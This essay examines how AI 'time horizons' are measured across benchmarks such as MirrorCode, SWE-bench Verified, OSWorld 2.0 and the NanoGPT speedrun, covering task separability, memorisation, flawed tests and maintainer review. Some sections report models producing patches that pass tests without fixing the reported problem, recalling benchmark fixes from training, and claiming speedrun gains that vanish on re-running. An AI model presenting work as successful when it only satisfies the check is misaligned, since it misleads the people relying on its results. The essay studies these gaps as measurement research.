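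The missing examples may explain part of the difference, but the two benchmarks also use different programs and test different sets of models. To measure the effect of example tests, someone would have to run the same model on the same programs, with the same budget, both with and without the examples. The results show that an exact target and automatic scoring aren't enough to produce long horizons, since *ProgramBench* has both and the models did poorly on it.

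Yang and colleagues also found that models tend to put everything in a single file, which differs sharply from how people organise code. *MirrorCode* wouldn't penalise this, since it compares only the programs' output, but an engineer who had to maintain the code for years might reject it. *MirrorCode*'s scoring therefore penalises small errors more than a typical client would but doesn't measure how well the code is organised. If Epoch AI's estimate of 2 to 17 weeks includes time for writing maintainable code, it overstates how long a person would need to do what the model had to do.

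### One long task or forty short ones?

A task can take weeks because it is difficult throughout or because it contains many small pieces of work. METR tries to exclude the second kind from its suite by requiring each task to be a coherent unit that people can't trivially split into independent pieces. Searching a 10-million-word text for a few facts would break this rule, because a hundred people could each search a hundredth of it.

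Gotree is a little harder to split up. Its commands all work on the same kind of tree, so they presumably share the code that reads a tree from a file, stores it and writes it out. Someone has to design that shared code first, and a mistake in it could affect every command. Once it works, four engineers could probably take ten commands each and rarely need to talk. Gotree therefore seems to satisfy METR's rule, but much of the work can still be divided.

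To see how much this could matter, suppose gotree consisted of 40 independent commands of equal length. Each would then take a person 2 to 17 hours instead of 2 to 17 weeks. That range includes Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, so the gap might seem to disappear.

But the model has to get all 40 commands right. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, its chance of success on a two-hour task is about 82%. If it had one attempt at each command, its chance of completing all 40 would be about one in 2,200. METR's curve predicts a 16% chance of success on a single 80-hour task, so splitting the work up would make success less likely.

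Feedback makes success much more likely. Suppose the model can test each command and try again if it is wrong, up to a total of three attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of getting a given command right rises to 99.5%, and its chance of getting all 40 right rises to 81%. If each command would take a person 17 hours, the model needs to be allowed up to eight attempts per command to have a better than even chance of completing them all.

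The benefit is smaller in practice than in this example. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that misinterprets a command once may well do so again, and the visible tests miss some errors. But the example shows why separable parts and good feedback help so much together, as the model can repair one command without disturbing the other 39.

Separability can't explain all of *MirrorCode*'s results. By the time of the podcast, models could rebuild the CommonMark program, whose rules interact much more than gotree's commands seem to. In Markdown, for instance, a list can contain a quotation that contains another list, and the program has to handle every combination. Pkl is a whole language, so its features also have to work together. The code checker ruff consists largely of separate rules, but it was the hardest program to rebuild.

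One commenter on the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* thinks that long tasks in general are like this, and that a 16-hour task is basically two eight-hour tasks "stapled together". If that were true, *MirrorCode* would differ from METR's suite only in degree. Nobody has measured how separable the tasks in either suite are, so we don't know how much of the gap separability explains.

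### Memorised code and practised skills

Epoch AI acknowledges that models have probably seen the source code of many *MirrorCode* programs in training, because the programs are open source, so it screened them for signs that models had memorised the code. Models rebuilt several programs without such signs and failed to rebuild some with them.

These results are evidence against the simplest version of the memorisation explanation, because models succeeded on some programs without detectable memorisation and failed on others whose code they had partly memorised. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, but doesn't rule out that it helped.

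Memorisation could have helped considerably. Models are more likely to have memorised well-known programs, which have more copies online, but many of these programs are also large. A model might fail to finish such a program because of its size, even though memorised code helped it rebuild most of it. To measure how much memorisation helps, Epoch AI would have to compare programs of similar difficulty with and without signs of memorisation.

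Rebuilding gotree in several languages offers some further evidence. The original is written in Go, so a model working in another language can't just copy it from memory. But the model could still remember how the original is organised and translate it piece by piece, which would let it skip much of the planning that *MirrorCode* is meant to test.

Models have seen relatively little code in training in Ada, the rarer of the two main leaderboard languages. If a model rebuilds a program in Go but not in Ada, it has probably understood what the program does but has had too little practice with Ada. Similar results in both languages would show that the model's skill doesn't depend on having seen a lot of code in one language, though it could still have practised rebuilding programs.

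No memorisation screen can detect that kind of practice, because the model may have practised on different programs. Rebuilding programs is very well suited to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a developer can take any open-source program with a text interface, run it on thousands of inputs, and reward a model for producing the same outputs.

At least one research group has used something similar for training. *MindForge* (2026) teaches small language models software engineering through what it calls source-free program synthesis, in which they write programs without the original source code. The paper shows that such training is practical, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 this way, because it appeared in July 2026, after Epoch AI had tested the model.

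Keeping three programs private doesn't solve this problem either, because it prevents developers from training on those tasks but not on similar ones. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, said on its podcast that it is hard to know whether a company has bought a training environment that resembles a hidden benchmark.

Epoch AI expects the skills *MirrorCode* measures to carry over to programs that models have never seen. This is plausible whether those skills came from general ability or from practice on similar tasks. That doesn't mean the same models could complete weeks of a different kind of work. Testing that would require experiments that separately vary how precise and how familiar a task is.

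### What *MirrorCode* would add to METR's suite

The same LessWrong post asked why METR didn't simply add more long tasks. Lawrence Chan, who works at METR, replied in a comment that METR was working on it and gave *MirrorCode* as an example. He wrote that, unfortunately, *MirrorCode* was less representative of the tasks already in the suite, and that models seemed to have partly saturated it while it was still being developed.

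Adamczewski gives a similar account of the saturation. He had expected *MirrorCode* to be very hard, but models could already do many of the tasks he created early on. This is stronger evidence of rapid progress than a high score on an old benchmark, since models had little opportunity to train on the finished tasks. He could still add larger programs, but he was very uncertain whether models would fail on them or just need more tokens.

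An experiment by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini gives a reason to expect some failures. Carlini had Claude write a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. As Adamczewski understands it, Carlini stopped when progress seemed to stall and attempts to improve the compiler introduced new bugs. He may also have reached his spending limit of about $20,000. Claude might therefore have been able to continue, but the experiment suggests that a large program can become harder to change as it grows, even when the goal is precise.

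Chan's other concern, about how representative the tasks are, would remain even if *MirrorCode* were much harder. METR's suite covers several kinds of work, while every *MirrorCode* task is to rebuild an existing program. Suppose METR added the 15 medium and large programs to the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 suite. If the programs all took people at least that long, about a third of the long tasks would be *MirrorCode* tasks. The best models' time horizons would then depend heavily on how well they rebuild programs.

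## SWE-bench Verified: known tasks, and patches that pass tests but fail review

Models may have remembered some of the code for *MirrorCode*'s long tasks, and an engineer might not accept the programs they wrote. Researchers have studied both problems more closely on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Its tasks are far shorter than *MirrorCode*'s long ones, and only three of the 500 are estimated to take more than four hours.

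The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Each task is based on an issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects. A programmer has already resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change to the code. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own changes, called a patch. A program then runs tests on the patched code. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others passed before and are run again to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model never sees the tests, and its patch has to pass them all.

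Some issues were too vague and some tests rejected good fixes, so OpenAI had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed by three software engineers. In 2024 it published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. These tasks have fairly clear goals and automatic scoring, but they give the model much less feedback than *MirrorCode* does. The model can run the code and write its own tests, but it has no finished program to compare its results with.

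### A trend that is probably too steep

Kwa and colleagues based their 70-day doubling time for SWE-bench Verified, about half as long as on METR's own tasks, on published results for six models. The weaker models had much shorter horizons there than on METR's tasks:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
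| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew about sixfold on METR's tasks and 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the task lengths are inaccurate. Annotators estimated, without timing anyone, how long each of the 500 tasks would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. They sorted the tasks into four ranges (under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours). Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean of each range as the task length, so every task in the lowest range counts as 3.9 minutes long.

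They then had their own baseliners try six of the tasks. Four tasks from the lowest range took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33 minutes, more than eight times the assumed length. Two tasks from the one-to-four-hour range averaged 132 minutes, close to the assumed 120. For newcomers, then, the estimates are much too low for the easiest tasks and about right for harder ones. Weak models solve mostly easy tasks, so the error shortens their horizons most and makes later progress look faster.

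A rough check supports this for the weakest models. Multiplying Claude 3 Opus's horizon by the same factor of about eight gives 7 minutes, close to its 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, and GPT-4's becomes 10 minutes, compared with 8.6. But GPT-4o's becomes 50 minutes, compared with 9.2, so the same correction can't be right for every model. Four baselines that range from 8 to 84 minutes are also weak evidence for the size of the error. The trend could also be too steep if newer models had seen more of the fixes in training.

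### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting results on the benchmark, which it had helped create. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations caused the remaining failures.

It audited 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked every problem they reported. In 59.4% of the tasks they found faults serious enough to make success extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable person:

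- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests insist on details of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests for the code checker pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails immediately.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for things that the issue doesn't ask for. One pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.
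- The remaining 5.1% have other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved all the other tasks would score about 84%, so the best score of 80.9% left little room for legitimate improvement.

These scoring faults are separate from memorisation, and they make horizons too short because correct work counts as failure. But memorisation can help a model pass despite them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the web framework involved, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A model without that knowledge could have fixed the bug properly and still failed.

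OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and found similar faults. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to define what any acceptable solution must do.

### Do models remember the fixes?

OpenAI also tested for memorisation directly by having GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its prompts to draw out details they hadn't been shown. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each reproduced the substance of an original fix from a hint, and Opus 4.5 also quoted a code comment word for word. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of its description and fix, including the exact line numbers. Such details are practically impossible to guess. OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks, so its test shows that some memorisation occurred but not how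 common it is.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tried to measure it. They gave models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but none of the code, and asked which file needed to change. The best accuracy on SWE-bench Verified was 76%. On 245 similar tasks from other popular projects, such as NumPy and PyTorch, it was 53%.

The comparison matters because a model can answer correctly without remembering the fix. Issues often contain error messages or lines of code that reveal the location, and anyone who knows a project well can guess where a feature is. Clues and general familiarity can get a model to 53%. The extra 23 points suggest something more specific to the benchmark's projects, although their files may simply be easier to guess. Liang and colleagues also removed functions from the code and asked models to fill them in without a specification.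 Up to 35% of the five-token sequences in the models' versions matched the original, compared with at most 18% on other benchmarks.

In a newer experiment, *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, while experts checked its responses for correct details that hadn't yet been revealed. Every model showed signs of exposure on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the fix or its tests. The 18% is the better estimate of memorised solutions, because the 65% includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function. Chen and colleagues didn't use unfamiliar projects to measure how often a model could infer those names.

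A model may also recall a fix without needing it to solve the task. Disguising the projects' code is a better test. When Chen and colleagues did this, pass rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, but they did not fall on 110 tasks newer than the model tested.

Some tasks include their own answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check by Aleithan and colleagues (2024), who found that for 32.67% of successful patches, the issue or its comments already contained the solution. This would inflate an ordinary benchmark score, but it should matter less for a time horizon, because a person who reads the same issue also finishes sooner, and an accurate task length would reflect that.

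Some researchers think exposure has little effect. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) relies on a finding from the original SWE-bench paper that a task's difficulty doesn't depend on when the issue was resolved. If memorisation helped, models should do better on older issues, which are more likely to be in their training data. That was a reasonable test in 2023, but it can't rule out memorisation in current models, which could have seen every fix in the benchmark. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened SWE-bench Verified for signs of memorisation when it released Opus 4.7, much as Epoch AI did for *MirrorCode*, and left the suspicious tasks out of its headline score.

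### The same patches before a stricter judge

Cleaner tests and unfamiliar tasks still would not show whether a project could use the models' patches. To study this, METR had people review patches that an automated grader had already scored.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects outside SWE-bench. The issues had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours each on average. The model passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then examined one patch for each of 15 issues and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code.

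Four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor or missing documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and two had other code quality problems. Only one failed to do what the issue required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a test-passing patch acceptable, about a third of the time the whole job had taken.

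Those results are from a tiny sample, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects. The prompt also didn't explicitly ask for documentation or additions to the project's test suite, so the reviewers were partly judging whether the model had worked out what an experienced contributor would include.

For its next study, in March, METR (2026) recruited four people who maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches that five models wrote for 95 of the benchmark's issues, and said whether they would merge each one. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which had been one of the main complaints in the earlier study.

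The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches without being told which patches were human-written. Although the projects had merged all of them, the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR treats this shortfall as noise in the maintainers' decisions and divides the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that 34% counts as 50%. If maintainers recognised some human patches from their project's history, the 68% is too high and the models' adjusted rates are slightly too low.

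After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points without it. The number of test-passing patches ranged from 30 for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which implies an average pass rate of about 56%. Maintainers would therefore have merged patches for about 21% of the issues, or 31% after the adjustment.

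Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, but they also found patches that broke other code and some that passed the tests without fixing the reported problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also had more of these more basic failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit casts doubt on that assumption, but when maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, they found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests. Correcting for that error hardly changed METR's results. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely, and because a faulty test makes no difference when the patch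 is wrong anyway.

### From 50 minutes to eight

METR also calculated time horizons from both sets of judgements:

| Model | Horizon according to the tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

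METR describes Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon as roughly seven times longer when success means passing the tests than when it means passing review. Both horizons are based on the same patches, so the models' instructions, feedback and training were the same, and only the standard for success changed. This is the clearest evidence so far that automatic scoring can by itself lengthen a horizon considerably.

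The size of the effect is less certain, because these horizons appear to use the maintainers' raw decisions, and maintainers also rejected a third of the human patches. Elsewhere, METR adjusts for this by counting 34% acceptance as 50%. Doing the same here would roughly double the horizons based on maintainers' decisions, if success falls with task length as steeply as it does on METR's suite. The difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would then be about threefold.

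The time estimates probably exaggerate the gap between the two horizons too. METR used the same annotators' ranges, which are least accurate for the shortest tasks, and an eight-minute horizon depends more heavily on those tasks than a 50-minute horizon does. The gap would be smaller if METR had used newcomers' times.

The absolute values shouldn't be taken literally either. Kwa and colleagues put o1 at 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, about the same as METR's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much later model. The two calculations used different sets of issues, different weights and probably different scaffolds. GPT-5's horizon on SWE-bench Verified, 39 minutes, is less than a fifth of its horizon on METR's own suite, although both were scored automatically.

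METR is confident that time horizons are shorter when based on maintainers' judgements than on tests, but not that they are growing more slowly. Its adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). On scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

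In Kwa and colleagues' experiment on METR's private code, the models did about as well as expected even with maintainers as judges, which seems to conflict with the merge study. But those maintainers could give partial credit for a useful but unfinished patch, while the merge study gave none. The expectation was also based on contractors' much longer times.

Even when training overlap is held fixed, it can affect the size of the gap between passing the tests and passing maintainer review. A model that can reproduce the merged fix from its training data can satisfy both, so the gap might be wider on unfamiliar issues.

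### No chance to revise

The main objection to METR's comparison is that the models had only one attempt. A human contributor whose pull request has a clumsy function or a missing explanation usually gets comments, makes changes and submits it again. OpenAI notes that pull requests often go through long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. The human patches in the study were the versions that projects finally merged, so they had already benefited from any such exchange.

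METR doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems with style and project conventions. The study's horizons of two to eight minutes therefore reflect how often a first draft is good enough to merge, and are weak evidence of what the same models could finish with a reviewer's help. The study also includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

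The objection doesn't justify the 50-minute figure, however, because passing the tests didn't make a patch acceptable. A third measurement could address the objection by giving the model the maintainer's comments and letting it try again. METR proposes comparing how long AI agents and people take to reach a finished patch. That comparison would have to include the maintainer's time, since a model that needs five rounds of detailed comments may save the maintainer little work.

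## Automatically scored tasks on which horizons are short: computer use and the NanoGPT speedrun

The maintainers' reviews of SWE-bench Verified patches suggest that automatic scoring can lengthen a horizon, but automatic scoring alone isn't enough to produce a long one. Models have had very short horizons on ordinary computer use, even though a program can score those tasks too. On the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest with an exact score, AI agents working alone improved a recent record by only about 1.5%.

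### Estimating a horizon from one percentage

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. It reused published scores, which for many benchmarks are a single percentage per model. METR's usual method requires a model's result on every task, because it estimates both the horizon and the slope of the curve relating success to task length. One percentage can't determine both, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, the average on its own suite. It then found the horizon at which the curve predicts the model's actual score, given how long the benchmark's tasks take people.

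This works best when a model gets about half the tasks right. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people two minutes and the other half take eight. A model that scores 50% has a four-minute horizon whatever the slope. A model that scores 90% has a horizon of about an hour if the slope is 0.6, but 19 minutes if it is 1.2. Both figures are extrapolations, since no task takes longer than eight minutes.

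METR encountered this error on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The true slope there was much steeper than 0.6, so the shortcut overestimated the strongest models' horizons. On METR's own suite, the shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's.

The human times were often rough too. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, timed himself on 28 mathematics problems and estimated the LiveCodeBench times from his own practice for job interviews. For OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, METR divided the lengths of recorded demonstrations by 0.72, because people had completed only 72% of the tasks. Such errors could easily change a horizon by a factor of two or three, but probably not by a factor of 40.

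### Computer use was about two years behind

The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on mathematics contests, difficult science questions, competitive programming and METR's suite. Their horizons on visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, so a model with a 100-minute horizon on software would have had a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes on computer use. Computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as the others, so they were about two years behind.

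These levels are out of date, since the best horizon on METR's suite has risen from under two hours to at least 16 hours. But the comparison is still useful because programs score both kinds of task, so automatic scoring can't explain a gap between them.

In two of METR's other domains, the measured time horizon depends heavily on how task length is defined. For video, METR tried using the length of the clip. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about clips under two minutes and 67.4% about clips of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its success would fall below half only for clips longer than 1,000 minutes. But a person can skip through a long video and answer the question in much less time than it takes to watch, so this result is not evidence of a 17-hour time horizon.

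For driving, METR used reports from Tesla owners using the company's Full Self-Driving software. An hour of driving without the driver having to take over counts as success on an hour-long task. If takeovers happen at a constant average rate of one every k minutes, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This equals one half when t = k ln 2, so the horizon is about 0.69k. The driving horizon doubled roughly every 20 months, far more slowly than the others. METR thinks that Waymo, a rival company, is probably far ahead of Tesla, so this trend may be a poor guide to the best self-driving systems.

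Similarly, METR found that the prices of freelance jobs in SWE-Lancer did not predict o1's success. This surprised METR because the work seems close to that in HCAST and SWE-bench Verified, where longer tasks are harder. A price may reflect a client's urgency or bargaining as well as the hours needed, so SWE-Lancer is weak evidence that task length doesn't affect success. METR recommends reporting the share of the total fees that a model earns instead of a horizon in dollars.

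### Full and partial completion on OSWorld

The original OSWorld tasks are simple jobs in popular open-source programs. Epoch AI's examples are adding page numbers to a document and exporting a spreadsheet as a CSV file. Models can now do most of the tasks. In August 2026, the top score on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which covers a revised version of the benchmark, was 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% without the text descriptions of screen elements that some systems use.

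The median task takes a person about two minutes. If every task took that long and the slope were 0.6, a score of 86% would correspond to a horizon of about 16 minutes. That would be a large improvement on one or two minutes, but it is extrapolated from tasks that are mostly much shorter, so researchers needed longer tasks to measure how far models can get.

*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 computer-use tasks, which take humans a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the model has to submit an expenses claim. The instruction is a single sentence, and the model must find the rules in a guide, the amounts in receipts and bank records, and the employee's details in an old report. While it is working, a new email may arrive that changes what it should claim.

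After the attempt, the scoring program checks the state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Language models judge checkpoints worth only 11.5% of the total score. Results are reported either as full completion, which requires every checkpoint to pass, or as a partial score, which is the average share of checkpoints passed. The table gives results from late November 2026, mostly from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard of Snorkel AI, which helped with the benchmark, and from Steel.dev, which collects published scores.

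| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Who reported the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 5 (second entry) | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | not listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, on a subset of the tasks |
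| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's developers |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | The benchmark's developers |

Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 twice with the same effort setting and doesn't explain how the entries differ. They may come from different versions of the benchmark, since Steel.dev warns that the June and August versions differ in tasks and grading. Small differences between models in this table are therefore weak evidence about which model is better.

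The difference between full and partial completion matters much more. In its best entry, Opus 5 passed all the checkpoints on 44% of the tasks. Its partial score was 78%, so it must have passed about 60% of the checkpoints on the other tasks. Whether partial completion is useful depends on the job. A half-edited video may save someone work, but an expenses claim with the wrong account code will be sent back.

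With METR's shortcut, the estimated horizon could depend heavily on which score is used. If every task took 1.6 hours and the slope were 0.6, Opus 5's 44% success rate would give a horizon of about 74 minutes. Treating its partial score of 78% as a success rate would give almost seven hours. Only the first figure is comparable to a time horizon, because a model could get a partial score of 78% without finishing any task.

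Opus 4.7 fully completed 18.2% of the tasks at best, which gives it a horizon of about 17 minutes by the same rough method. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite, roughly 40 times as long. This gap is at the lower end of the range METR found in 2025.

Even the 17-minute estimate may be too high. On tasks under 45 minutes, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had success rates of only 20% to 24%, lower than expected for a 17-minute horizon. Success rates fell further with task length, reaching zero on tasks longer than 163 minutes. The benchmark's developers chose tasks with difficulties that earlier benchmarks had neglected, such as instructions that change halfway through, so part of the gap may come from their choice of tasks rather than from computer use in general.

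### Misplaced clicks and missed messages

Models might struggle with computer use because they can't see the screen well. METR suggested a similar explanation in 2025, although it blamed poor tooling. The original OSWorld paper had reported inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of 550 failed attempts. The models often planned the right steps and then clicked in the wrong place. Better vision, or a tool that let the model select a button by name, might have fixed some of these errors.

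METR itself noted a problem with this explanation. Models had similarly short horizons on WebArena, another benchmark in its study, which gives them the underlying text and structure of web pages so they don't have to find buttons in an image. Something besides difficulty with clicking must have limited their performance there.

The failures on *OSWorld 2.0* suggest that models lose track of what a task requires, or never find out. In a purchasing task, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the model is reading another request, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted vendors. Models often kept following the old rules. In a visa application, weaker models submitted the form with financial evidence missing, although they could have asked a simulated user for it. These models could see the screen well enough to do most of the work.

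GPT-5.5 provides further evidence, because it often avoided the screen and spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs. It also earned more partial credit than Opus 4.7 on tasks that needed visual precision (51.2% compared with 43.9%). Yet it fully completed no more tasks than Opus 4.7. Its results were about the same with step limits of 150, 300 and 500.

Perception still matters for some tasks. In a hotel booking task, an advertisement keeps moving around the screen. The model sees the button that closes it, but the button has moved by the time the model clicks. A person deals with this almost without thinking. But only six of the 108 tasks involve a screen that keeps changing in this way, so they can't account for most of the failures. Better vision could help more with the 45 tasks that require visual precision.

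*OSWorld 2.0* combines automatic scoring with instructions that leave the model to work out much of the goal. The model also gets little feedback, because the scoring program checks only the final state of the computer. In *MirrorCode*, by contrast, the model can compare its program's output with the original's at any time. The short horizons on computer use show that automatic scoring alone doesn't produce long ones, but a complete goal and good feedback, both of which the NanoGPT speedrun has, might still be enough.

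### An exact score on the speedrun

NanoGPT is a small, publicly available program for training language models. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a model with it as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The clock stops when the model's validation loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't trained on, falls to 3.28. Contestants may change the model's design, the training schedule and much else. By April 2026 they had set 82 records and reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

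In a July study, METR (2026) had six models try to improve on record 78 of the NanoGPT speedrun, which was set in March 2026 and took 85.56 seconds. Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including tokens and chips. It could run as many experiments as its budget allowed and score its latest version at any time.

Training time can be measured exactly, but it varies slightly between runs of the same code. A model that keeps its fastest result from many runs will therefore seem to improve even if it has changed nothing useful. To check for this, METR ran each claimed improvement at least 40 more times. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, but Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster (1.3 seconds on an 85-second run) and GPT-5.5 had made it about 1% faster.

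Those gains were small, but human contributors were also making small improvements by then. METR needed to know what a person would have achieved for the same money.

### How much a 1% speed-up costs

METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. The records took them about 142 hours in total, mostly spent on ideas that failed. Together, the records made training 9.8% faster, which is roughly 14 hours for each 1%. The time spent on a record was only loosely related to the speedup. One record took five hours and gave a 1.3% improvement, while another took 25 hours and gave 0.7%.

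METR also had Opus 4.6 estimate the human effort behind each record from the code and the discussion around it. The model estimated about 10 hours for each 1% speed-up, but for the six records covered in the interviews, the contributors' own estimates totaled 1.58 times the model's. METR therefore raised the figure to about 16 hours. It assumed a wage of $150 an hour and rounded the resulting cost to $2,500 for each 1% speed-up.

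This price could easily be too low. One contributor reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over the year, which METR didn't count. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. METR also left out the cost of chips, but this was small, at about $3,000 to $4,000 per contributor across all their records.

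### The expenditure horizon

METR combined the two sets of costs in a new measure. A model's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as a person would with the same money. Below that budget the model is the better buy, and above it the person is. If a(x) is the model's percentage speed-up after spending x dollars, the horizon is the point X at which

a(X) = X / 2,500

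Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of $3,300. After spending that much, it had made training about 1.3% faster, a gain for which a person would also have charged $3,300. Beyond that point, a person would have achieved more for the same money. At METR's rate, $10,000 would buy a 4% speed-up from a person, while Opus 4.8 ended with about 1.5%.

GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300, and GPT-5's and Opus 4.1's were $0. The other two models' horizons were between $600 and $3,300. All of these budgets are tiny compared with the roughly $250,000 of labour that METR thinks people have put into the speedrun.

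The result depends heavily on the price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The models' ability is the same in every row, but a model has to be very efficient to compete at all when human labor is cheap, while even a small gain is worth a lot when labor is expensive.

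The speedrun is one open-ended problem that nobody ever completes, so there is no success rate from which to calculate a 50% time horizon. Dividing $3,300 by $150 gives 22 hours for Opus 4.8, but that figure is therefore not a time horizon.

Unlike a time horizon, an expenditure horizon also depends on how much the model costs to run, so cheaper tokens or chips could increase it without any change in what the model can do. If a model improved so much that people never overtook it, the model would have no expenditure horizon, because the model's curve and the human curve would never meet.

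METR could instead have chosen a fixed gain, such as 1%, and reported how much each model spent to reach it. In another July note, METR (2026) points out that this amount is finite only if the model can reach the target. GPT-5 found no real improvement, so its cost for a 1% gain would be undefined, while its expenditure horizon is zero.

### Would cheaper experiments have helped?

Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR had given the models continuous access to 32 H100 chips, which they seem to have used inefficiently. One could object that the models' horizons were short because METR's set-up was wasteful.

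The objection has a limited effect on the result. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster in total, and a person would have charged about $3,750 for that. Even if Opus 4.8 had done this for free, its expenditure horizon could not have exceeded $3,750. For GPT-5.5 the limit is about $2,500. Both models were already close to these limits, so more good ideas would have helped them much more than cheaper experiments. Cheaper experiments might have let them try more ideas, but the ones they did try give little reason to expect that the extra ones would have worked.

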